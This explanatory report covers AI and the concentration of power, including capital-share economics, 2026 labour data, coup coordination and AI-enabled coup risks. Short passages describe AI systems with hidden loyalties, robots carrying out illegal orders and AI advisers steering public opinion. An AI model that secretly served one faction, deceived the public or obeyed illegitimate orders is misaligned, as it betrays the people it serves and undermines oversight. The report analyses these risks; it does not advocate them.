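# AI and the concentration of power: one dominant actor or several, and whether redistribution could survive capture

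## The question and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence could give a few people most income and most of the means of controlling everyone else. Rulers and owners have always needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and carry out orders, and that need has limited what they could do to everyone else. Machines that could do most of this work would weaken that limit. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, though with high uncertainty about its scope and remedies.

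The usual proposed remedy is redistribution, moving income or ownership from those who hold more to those who hold less through taxes, transfers or grants of assets. A state pension paid from general taxation is one example. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) names universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, as the standard answer to AI that replaces labour. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* adds free public services, gifts of shares or other assets to each person, and state-owned funds that pay dividends. White (2025), in *From innovation to inequality*, counts AI leaders among the strongest advocates of a basic income. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* quotes the entrepreneur Elon Musk going further, predicting more than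 a basic income without specifying who would pay for it: "There will be universal high income (not merely basic income)."

### A promise and the people who handle it

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, AI systems produce four-fifths of all income. Five people control the company that runs those systems. They have promised every citizen a monthly payment, and the promise is now law. The company pays a tax to the treasury, parliament votes the money into a fund, an agency keeps the list of citizens, and a payments firm sends out the money. If all goes well, life there may resemble a much richer Norway with AI in place of oil, a picture that *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Alexander, 2025) quotes from the essay on capital.

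Anyone along that route could break the promise. The five could report smaller profits or move the company's legal home abroad. Ministers could spend the tax on themselves and their police. A clerk could add invented names to the list and collect their payments. The payments firm could raise its fee a little every year.

It is harder to say who could stop them. A strike by citizens would have little effect because machines do the work, and so would a refusal to pay tax because the state lives on the company's money. Soldiers could refuse an order, unless the army has replaced them with drones. Votes, courts and newspapers remain a check for as long as somebody has to heed them. Other powerful parties, such as a rival AI company, a general, a neighbouring state or a minister who wants to be prime minister, might also step in, though perhaps for their own benefit.

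OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once made a broadly similar promise. It capped its investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with all further profit to go to a nonprofit. Alexander guessed that the nonprofit would hand the money out as a basic income, but noted that nobody had ever made its exact mission clear. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to change the structure, and an investor said there was "a lot of talk" about lifting the cap. The obstacles Alexander saw were legal, from regulators and from past donors who might sue.

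A middleman is anyone who handles a transfer before it reaches its recipient and can keep part of it or attach conditions to it. Everyone between the five owners and the citizen is a middleman, and so is a cousin who carries a migrant's wages home to the village. Leakage is the share of a transfer that leaves the budget but never reaches its intended recipients. If a town spends 100 euros on school lunches and the children receive 70 euros' worth of food, leakage is 30 per cent.

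Capture is a wider term. It means that the people who control a rule, office or fund use it for their own benefit instead of for the public it should serve. Taxi owners have captured a licensing board if they run it and refuse licences to all newcomers. Capture can happen without leakage. For example, a village head may hand over every bag of relief rice at full weight, but only after each family has promised him its vote. Capture can also keep society from correcting a concentration of power. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* treats elite capture, slow public awareness and slow politics as one compounding failure, in which society reacts too late.

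The citizens in the example have lost their leverage. A group has leverage when it can make the powerful take account of it by withholding something, such as labour, taxes, votes or obedience, or by threatening revolt. Refuse collectors, for example, have a great deal of leverage in a hot August, when uncollected rubbish rots quickly.

### Power is more than money

Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They divide it into economic, political, military and "epistemic" power, which is power over what people know and believe. A dairy that buys all the milk in a valley has economic power because it can set the price. A mayor who decides who gets a building permit has political power. Soldiers at a roadblock have military power because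 they can decide who passes, regardless of the law. The editor of a town's only newspaper has epistemic power, since most of the town will never hear of a scandal the paper leaves out.

People who hold one of these can often buy another, but dividing one fairly does not mean the rest are divided fairly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher who wrote the survey on power concentration, described a scenario in which Americans are growing rich and vote for whichever candidate offers the nicest material benefits. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy, steers investment and shapes what everyone reads. Redistribution has worked for income in this scenario, but the recipients could do little if the payments stopped.

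Concentration of power therefore needs its own definition. Here it means that few people can make decisions that bind everyone else, and that others can do little to stop them. For example, one landlord might hold most of the votes in the owners' association of a block of flats. The other owners may be comfortable, but the landlord still decides which roof they get. Stead and Hobbs call concentration of power "extreme" only if AI helps one actor or a small group acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment matters most for a promised income, because voters can restore a benefit that a bad government has cut only if the next election can still change who governs.

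### One pole or several

In a unipolar world, one actor (a state, a company, a coalition or an AI system) is stronger than all the others together. In a multipolar world, several actors are each strong enough that none can overrule the rest. For example, a mother who owns 60 per cent of the shares in a family firm can make decisions alone. If three siblings own a third each, none can decide alone, but any two can outvote the third. Since a coalition counts as one actor, the firm can go from multipolar to unipolar if two siblings agree to vote together, even though no shares change hands.

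Polarity is also a matter of degree. Suppose one owner holds 45 per cent of a firm and fifty others hold 1.1 per cent each. This firm fits neither definition well, because the large owner can lose a vote but needs only five allies to win one.

Whether there is one dominant actor or several also depends on the level. North Korea has one ruler, while the world has several great powers. This combination is common. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in *Democracy Report 2026*, and no single state commands the world. For the monthly payment, the national level may matter most, because the treasury, the agency and the list of citizens are all in one country.

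The unipolar idea, as writers on AI use it, goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a word he took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. This is a stricter condition than unipolarity. A state with 60 per cent of the world's military strength is stronger than all the others combined, but it may still be unable to collect taxes in most of their cities.

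Bostrom's notion is looser in another way, because the "agency" need not be a government or even an organisation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. So would a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another, until it was in everyone else's interest to join. A singleton need not be monolithic either, since its inhabitants could pursue quite separate goals and elect the people who run it. There would then be one pole at the top and power widely spread below, the reverse of the North Korean case.

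Bostrom saw arguments for and against a singleton. It could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. If people set one up in advance, it might also share benefits more equitably than whichever state or clique later gained a decisive technological lead. The danger is that everyone's future would depend on a single actor. A badly run country today loses people to emigration, falls behind its competitors and may face intervention from abroad, and its citizens can draw hope from better-run societies. Under a bad singleton, there would be no outside society to provide these pressures or examples. Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth will, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton.

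### How spread out power is today

The present world is a long way from that by the ordinary measures, and no country comes near half of world output. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, $32.38 trillion in 2026, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in Zee News' *China is not catching up with America, It is falling further behind* (2026). That is about 26 per cent of the $126.3 trillion of world output in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Gallup gives the European Union 18 per cent and China 17. Adjusting for differences in local prices puts China first, with 19.6 per cent of world output in 2025, and the United States second, with 14.6, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

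Companies are far smaller. Amazon's revenue passed $700 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), equal to about 0.6 per cent of that year's world output. This comparison overstates Amazon's size, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while output counts only the value each producer adds. Amazon is the largest company in the world by revenue, according to the Global 500 list (Fortune, 2026). The combined revenue of all 500 companies is $43.1 trillion, more than a third of world output by the same inflated measure. These companies employ 70.2 million people, and their dependence on staff gives those workers leverage that AI could take away.

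Political power is less evenly spread than these economic shares might suggest. Nord and colleagues, whose Gothenburg institute rates political systems with the help of thousands of experts, find that 26 per cent of people, or 2.2 billion, lived in democracies at the end of 2025, and 74 per cent in autocracies. Of those in democracies, 1.6 billion lived in electoral democracies, which have free and fair elections, and only 0.6 billion in liberal ones, where courts and legislatures also check the executive. The United States moved from the liberal to the electoral group in 2025.

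The inputs to AI are even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the computing capacity for AI. The Associated Press's *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026), drawing on the fund's October forecast, reported that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment. So each stage of the supply chain has few owners, but they differ from stage to stage, and none holds the whole chain.

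### Two expectations about the promise

One argument is that middlemen would capture whatever AI's owners agreed to share. The money has to pass through at least one of them, and often several, each able to take a cut. A public without leverage has no way to punish those who keep the money or to attach conditions to it. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that rulers, once secure, would be tempted to backtrack whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no repercussions.

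A competing view is that diverse actors would restrain one another. Alexander imagines a stalemate between several big AI companies, or many smaller institutions with open-source AI. In either case, nobody could assemble "a coalition of 51% of powerful actors" and overthrow the government, so democratic rules would still apply and voters could tax the very rich. 80,000 Hours adds that most powerful people today stand to lose if one small group wins, so they have a reason to prevent it.

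Both could be right at once. Rivals might keep any one group from seizing the state while each of them skims the payment.

This report assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. Many researchers doubt that they will, but the question here is what people would do with AI that obeys them. The assumption rules out two possible checks on power and inequality. First, someone planning to seize power might hold back for fear that the AI would turn on its user, a possibility that 80,000 Hours raises. Second, an AI that followed its own moral judgement might level out inequalities by itself. Alexander considers this but does not expect it, since companies and governments would each prefer a system that obeys them. The assumption leaves open who the operator is. Developers could build a model to side with its parent company or with the government in a conflict, and Alexander suggests that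 officials should be asking which.

A promise to share is needed only if AI moves income from workers to owners, and it is in danger mainly if AI also lets a few people hold political power, so this report covers those two mechanisms first. The next question is whether one actor or several would lead, because that determines who could break the promise and who could enforce it. The third is why people in power would keep sharing when little compels them. These questions must be answered before testing the claim about middlemen against measured losses in real programmes, testing the claim about rivals against theory and experience, and comparing a world of rivals with a world that has one centre. The design choices depend on these findings: how to raise the money when capital can move abroad, whether to distribute it as cash, services, a public fund or shares, and how to keep a later government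 from undoing the arrangement.

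## How AI could move income from workers to owners

The capital share is the part of a country's output that goes to owners, as profit, interest and rent, rather than to workers. In developed countries it has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. If AI pushed it to 80 or 90 per cent, most people would depend on whatever the owners passed on. How likely that is depends on what has kept the share in that range and whether AI would remove that constraint.

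### Hammers and hands

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, uses hammers to explain how more capital could raise wages in the past. A carpenter's first hammer raises her output a great deal, but the third adds little because she has only two hands. As owners buy more hammers, each hammer earns less, and carpenters become scarcer relative to hammers and can ask for higher pay. The owners as a group may even earn less in total. Likewise, if the owners of a desert's wells kept digging until the place was a swamp, they would earn less, because the price of water would fall faster than their sales volume grew.

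On its own, this process would have pushed the capital share towards zero over two centuries of accumulation, but invention counteracted it. Most inventions save labour, so that one weaver can mind a dozen looms instead of one, and the extra looms stay useful. Machines and the effective labour to run them grew together, and spending on the two stayed in proportion, much as it does for left and right shoes.

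Workers' share of income has been only roughly stable, though. In the US nonfarm business sector, it was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). AI cannot explain most of that fall. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs overseas, among other causes.

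The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that accumulation by the rich widens inequality indefinitely unless a war or some other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think this will be true in the future, though it was not in the past. To dispute his account of the past, they cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines do not replace workers easily, at least in the United States. They add that among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as one would expect if capital needs workers to be productive.

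### The same machines, three outcomes

Economists put this reasoning into a formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital. The number r, which can be at most 1, sets how well machines can stand in for people. Suppose competition pays each machine and each worker what the last one adds to output. Owners then receive a·K^r·Y^(1 − r) and workers receive (1 − a)·L^r·Y^(1 − r). Dividing one by the other gives

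capital income / labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^r

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines replace workers, equals 1/(1 − r). In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) gives the example of firms that use 20 per cent more equipment per worker when wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment. Their elasticity is about 2. Adding machines lowers capital's share of income if the elasticity is below 1 (r is negative), raises it if the elasticity is above 1 (r is positive), and leaves it unchanged if the elasticity is exactly 1 (r is zero).

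In an economy with a capital share of one third, owners receive half as much as workers, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' is 0.5. If capital per worker rises 100-fold and technology stays the same, that ratio is multiplied by 100^r. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.005 and the capital share to about 0.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 5 and the capital share to about 83 per cent.

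| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Total output | Pay per worker | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | × 1.5 | × 2.2 | falls to about 1/45 |
| 1 | 33% | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | × 4.6 |
| 2 | 83% | × 16 | × 4 | × 40 |

Pay rises in every row. With an elasticity of 2, workers' share of income falls from two thirds to one sixth, but output grows sixteenfold, so they still earn more than with an elasticity of 0.5. A rising capital share therefore does not by itself make workers poorer, and Trammell and Patel allow that wages could be very high in the world they describe. But the table holds technology fixed. An invention that lets machines do whole jobs changes a or r, which can lower pay.

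The usual estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1. Trammell and Patel expect AI to raise it above 1 because robots can do the work that other machines need people for. They define full automation as a state in which every good and service has a machine-made version or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, but production would not need them. Additional robots would then remain useful no matter how many already existed, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100 per cent.

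Partial automation could instead raise workers' share of income, even as machines took over most tasks. If robots made everything except, say, nursing care, other goods would become cheap, and households would spend more of their money on nurses. Economists call this pattern the Baumol effect. A country that has automated 95 per cent of its work may therefore look very different from one that has automated all of it, and a plan for sharing AI's gains could seem unnecessary until quite late.

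### Who would own the machines

A high capital share would do little harm to equality if everyone owned the same amount of capital, but wealth in the US is distributed less equally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

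If every American's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63, in 2014. But the poorer half of Americans keep about half their wealth in housing, and company shares should gain far more value than housing, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

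The initial gap in wealth can then widen, because the rich tend to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. A large fund can pay for better managers and invest in deals that are closed to small savers. Suppose one family starts with ten times the wealth of another, and its fortune grows by 7 per cent a year while the other's grows by 4. The richer family would have about 41 times as much after fifty years and about 170 times as much after a hundred. In the past, accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, which helped families without a fortune catch up, but this would stop under full automation.

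Private markets could widen the gap in returns between rich and small investors. The sultan of Oman can buy a direct stake in Elon Musk's company xAI, but an ordinary American saver cannot do so through a workplace pension. By Trammell and Patel's figures, private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. They attribute the change mainly to the growing importance of technology that is secret or hard for outsiders to value. AI might help small investors by making such technology easier to price or by pooling many small savings, but Trammell and Patel expect the gap to narrow at best, and think it unlikely that the poor will ever earn the higher returns.

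Founders of new companies have also often become richer than families with old fortunes. If AI systems start and run the new companies, people without wealth lose this way of getting rich, because investors own the systems that do the founder's work and can leave them to their children.

Poor countries would lose their way of catching up with rich ones. For the past 75 years they have on average grown faster, because their many workers had few machines, so imported equipment and know-how quickly raised what those workers could produce. Once machines can run without workers, that advantage disappears, and incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa. The monthly payment in the hypothetical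 country of ten million could work perfectly without helping a neighbouring country that has no AI company to tax.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide, because owners can move new investment to wherever taxes are lowest.

### How far the share could rise

Albrecht accepts that AI could make machines much better substitutes for workers, and that capital's share of income would then rise. He objects to inferring from this that the share would reach 100 per cent, which he thinks could happen in two ways. Labour could become worthless, which would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people, with an infinite elasticity of substitution and no task in which humans keep a comparative advantage. Or labour could keep some value while capital grows without limit,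 until wages are negligible compared with profits.

Growth can continue without limit only if people keep building machines, and they do so only while the return is high enough. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year for waiting, and a machine must also earn back what it loses through wear. Albrecht compares capital to a leaky bucket that loses more water each year the fuller it gets, until everything poured in only replaces what leaks out. An elasticity above 1 sets a minimum return on machines, but growth is unlimited only if that minimum is more than enough to cover wear and the return savers want.

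The worked example shows how accumulation can stop early. With an elasticity of 2 and a starting capital share of one third, the return on each machine falls towards, but never below, a third of its starting level as machines multiply. Suppose the return starts at 12 per cent a year and savers need 9 per cent, 5 to cover wear and 4 to compensate them for waiting. They then stop adding machines once capital per worker reaches about two and a half times its starting level. The capital share settles at 44 per cent, even though machines replace workers easily throughout.

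Rapid progress makes this harder for the owners. A graphics chip loses value mostly because next year's chip is better, and Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent a year. At that rate, with another 3 per cent to compensate investors for waiting, a machine must earn 33 per cent a year to be worth buying, however many others already exist. Returns in the worked example would have to start at 99 per cent to have a floor of 33 per cent. Albrecht therefore thinks Trammell and Patel overlook a middle case, in which the capital share rises to 50, 60 or even 70 per cent and stays there, leaving wages large enough to tax or subsidise. He adds that a tax on capital could lower those wages by discouraging investment.

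The obsolescence argument is less decisive than the 33 per cent figure makes it seem. Next year's chip makes this year's obsolete by doing more for the same money, so a saver who replaces the old one gets more capacity than before. Progress raises the return that each machine must earn, but it may also raise what machines can earn. Albrecht grants that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 per cent in a fully automated economy, which would easily exceed the required return, but nobody has observed such an economy. Albrecht's argument holds only if returns eventually fall below the required level, perhaps because land or energy runs short.

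The difference between a capital share of 70 per cent and one of 100 per cent matters a great deal to anyone planning to share the gains. If everyone earned the same wage and the poorer half of the population owned 1 per cent of all capital, which is the proportion of public shares owned by the poorer half of American households, that half would receive about 34 per cent of national income at a capital share of one third, about 16 per cent at 70 per cent, and 1 per cent at 100 per cent. If redistribution failed in Albrecht's middle case, people would be much poorer relative to the owners, but most would still have a wage. If it failed at 100 per cent, they would have almost nothing to live on.

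Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-growing inequality requires a high elasticity and high returns, but also that some people persistently save more or earn more on their savings than others, and that governments redistribute little. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but lists several that the essay leaves unstated. Humans, not AI systems, must continue to own most capital and make the important decisions about it. States must also respect private property on any scale, even the ownership of galaxies. Assuming that AI obeys its operators mostly resolves the concern about AI systems as owners. The concern about property remains, because a government strong enough to protect an unlimited fortune could usually seize it too.

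### Work that people want from people

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that machines could ever supply everything people will pay for. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that buyers want some things because a human made or did them, and he expects abundant good AI art to make human art more valuable. He also points to farming, which employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later. Those replaced by machines found new kinds of work, much of it better paid and impossible to imagine beforehand. Trammell and Patel's worry about inequality in a world of plenty assumes that people there would still feel envy. If so, people should also still want each other's company and talent, and be willing to pay for them.

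Thompson's argument holds only if machines remain a poor substitute for human work, and that work is important enough to keep the elasticity for the whole economy below 1. A few surviving professions would not be enough. Trammell and Patel's argument can hold even if people keep some jobs, but only if buyers find the machine version of a product close enough to the human one that they don't rapidly shift their spending to the human one as the machine version becomes plentiful. Human football, for example, could thrive for centuries without weakening their argument, so long as it takes a small part of household budgets.

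The history of farm work supports his argument less than it seems to. Farm workers moved into factories and offices because machines could not yet do the work there. Under full automation, people would keep jobs only where customers preferred a human, and that preference may not spread pay very widely. He works in podcasting and cites it as a job nobody foresaw, but one podcaster can reach any number of listeners at no extra cost, so a few people can serve the whole market. Nursing or teaching would support many more workers if patients and parents kept insisting on humans.

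He also asks whether it matters who owns the robots once every material desire is met. Those desires will stay met only if the owners keep meeting them, which is what a promise of redistribution is supposed to ensure.

### The labour market in late 2026

American workers received 53.0 per cent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' earlier release, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), gave a lower figure for the previous quarter, which the bureau has presumably since revised. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent and hourly pay, after inflation, by 1.0 per cent. Income is therefore moving from workers to owners, as Trammell and Patel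 predict, but this shift began long before AI could have caused it.

Evidence of lost jobs is harder to interpret. The bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 announced layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 above trend since 2022. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) warns against subtracting one number from the other, since they cover different periods. Employers may not have carried out the layoffs they announced, and the count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling. The monthly numbers also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

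Reduced hiring may matter more than layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, found that white-collar employment, at about 31.9 million, was 1.5 million jobs below its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the gap to companies not hiring workers rather than laying them off. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the estimated shortfall assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

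Firms that use AI were about as likely to have cut staff as firms that do not, according to an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, published on 1 December. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 per cent of firms without it, and that 39 per cent of firms using AI had added staff. Beginners seem to bear most of the harm. Of the employers who gave AI some role in their cuts, 47 per cent said that inexperienced staff had suffered more, and 9 per cent said that experienced staff had. The survey may still miss job losses at firms whose rivals use AI better than they do.

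Estimates for the whole economy are small as well. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimates that AI reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over a year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, and the bank's economists think even these figures are probably too high. Federal Reserve economists reached a similar judgement from evidence gathered mostly by June. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come.

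The investment boom also makes the unemployment rate, which stood at 4 per cent in November, harder to interpret. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres and the accompanying rise in share prices have raised US output by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These jobs come from spending on AI rather than from its use, so they could disappear if the boom ended, and until then they may hide job losses elsewhere. Furman sees signs that AI is making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

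None of these figures measures how easily the newest AI replaces workers across the whole economy, so they cannot show whether the elasticity has begun to rise. Owners have already gained, however. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half.

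## How AI could let a few people hold political power

The rise in share prices since late 2022 has made the owners of the largest US technology companies much richer, but money alone does not let anyone run a country. Governments act through people who can refuse. In *These Parchment Barriers* (Ball, 2026), written for a new OpenAI blog on AI and free society, Dean Ball describes the state's monopoly on force as soldiers, police and a vast bureaucracy, all funded by taxes that people had to be willing to pay. A president who wants to cancel an election needs generals to pass on the order, soldiers to hold the streets and clerks to stop printing ballots. Any of them can resign, leak the plan or work slowly. Ball thinks states may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers, run offices without clerks and collect their revenue from data centres.

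### Why coups are difficult

A coup is an illegal seizure of the state by a small group. Political scientists treat it as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. The post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* takes this model from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh.

An officer who hears of a coup at dawn has to guess which side will win. Suppose that joining a successful coup would bring him a gain G, joining a failed one would cost him L, and staying in barracks would bring neither. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, he gains by joining only if

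p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L/(G + L)

If a treason conviction would be nine times as bad for an officer as a promotion would be good, joining a coup is worth the risk only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. That chance depends mostly on how many other officers join, and they are all trying to guess whether he will. A coup can therefore succeed or collapse within hours, depending on whether everyone believes it has already succeeded. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country, because they persuaded the other forces not to intervene.

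Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where officers expect one another to refuse to take part. Autocrats often protect themselves by setting one armed force to watch another. Democracies depend more on a shared belief that the elected government is legitimate, the number of separate offices a plotter would have to win over, and the professional norms of soldiers and officials. All of these protections work only if the plotter needs many people. Drones that obey the plotter would act without first judging, as officers do, whether others will join the coup.

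### What AI would change for a plotter

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The paper identifies three risk factors for a coup: AI staff loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Its example of loyalty to one leader is an army that buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the army wants them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order that a human soldier might have refused. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army signed the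 contract.

Machines that obeyed the new ruler would also make a coup harder to undo, since strikes would no longer hurt the government. The ruler could even replace the people who helped carry out the coup, and would then have no allies to keep happy and less reason to keep sharing the gains from AI.

Hidden loyalties are a danger because an AI system could appear to serve the public while secretly serving whoever had influenced its design.

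Exclusive access means that a few executives or officials let no one else use AI that is better than human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought calculates that if AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each able to work about five times as many hours as a person. Together the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders had to keep all of them willing to work. The advantage of an exclusive system would depend on how far behind rivals' systems are.

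These dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two also require armies and governments to use it. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a forecaster who writes as nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its operators. Most of that risk involves a head of government, either in an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI or in a democracy where the leader works with an AI company. Routes involving only a company leader account for about 8 percentage points, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, which are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. It suggests that people in the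 hypothetical country of ten million should worry about their prime minister at least as much as about the five owners.

### Power without a coup

A rich group can also gain power legally, by paying for the policies it wants. Gautam Mukunda, in a Bloomberg column summarised in Bulgarian by Investor.bg, compares AI companies with the British East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s almost a quarter of British MPs owned the company's shares or received payments from it. After winning the right to tax Bengal in 1765, the company raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. Britain took away the company's lands and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

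Mukunda reports that AI billionaires have already spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic primary, for New York's 12th congressional district. They backed different candidates, though, so they spent much of the money opposing one another.

Companies can also gain influence by becoming hard to replace. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that firms whose models run parts of finance, health care and public administration start to make decisions that public bodies used to make. A health ministry that cannot operate without one firm's system would find it hard to fine that firm.

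Surveillance helps people who already hold office. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) finds that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, though it also helps activists organise and expose corruption. A secret police force that once needed several officers to follow one dissident could use software to follow everyone. The technology need not be new. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study by Sania, Ziosi and Barez of six systems for surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information, in democracies as well as autocracies. One is a network of number-plate readers used by American neighbourhoods and businesses. The researchers looked for features such as the "symbolic safeguard", an oversight procedure with no real enforcement power.

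Control of information could prevent people from noticing any of this. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a US president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power. The government's economic models, which run on that company's systems, predict economic collapse if he goes ahead. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of them made by the merging companies, and hear that the merger serves the national interest. The president drops the proposal, and no one has broken a law.

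The speed of AI-driven change could weaken the remaining checks on power. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that courts and legislatures evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not cope with huge AI workforces. If AI packed ten years of ordinary change into one, a country that votes every four years would go through forty years' worth of change between elections, and twenty years' worth while waiting two years for a court ruling.

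### How well AI persuades people

Researchers have tested persuasion more thoroughly than any other part of this argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

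| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

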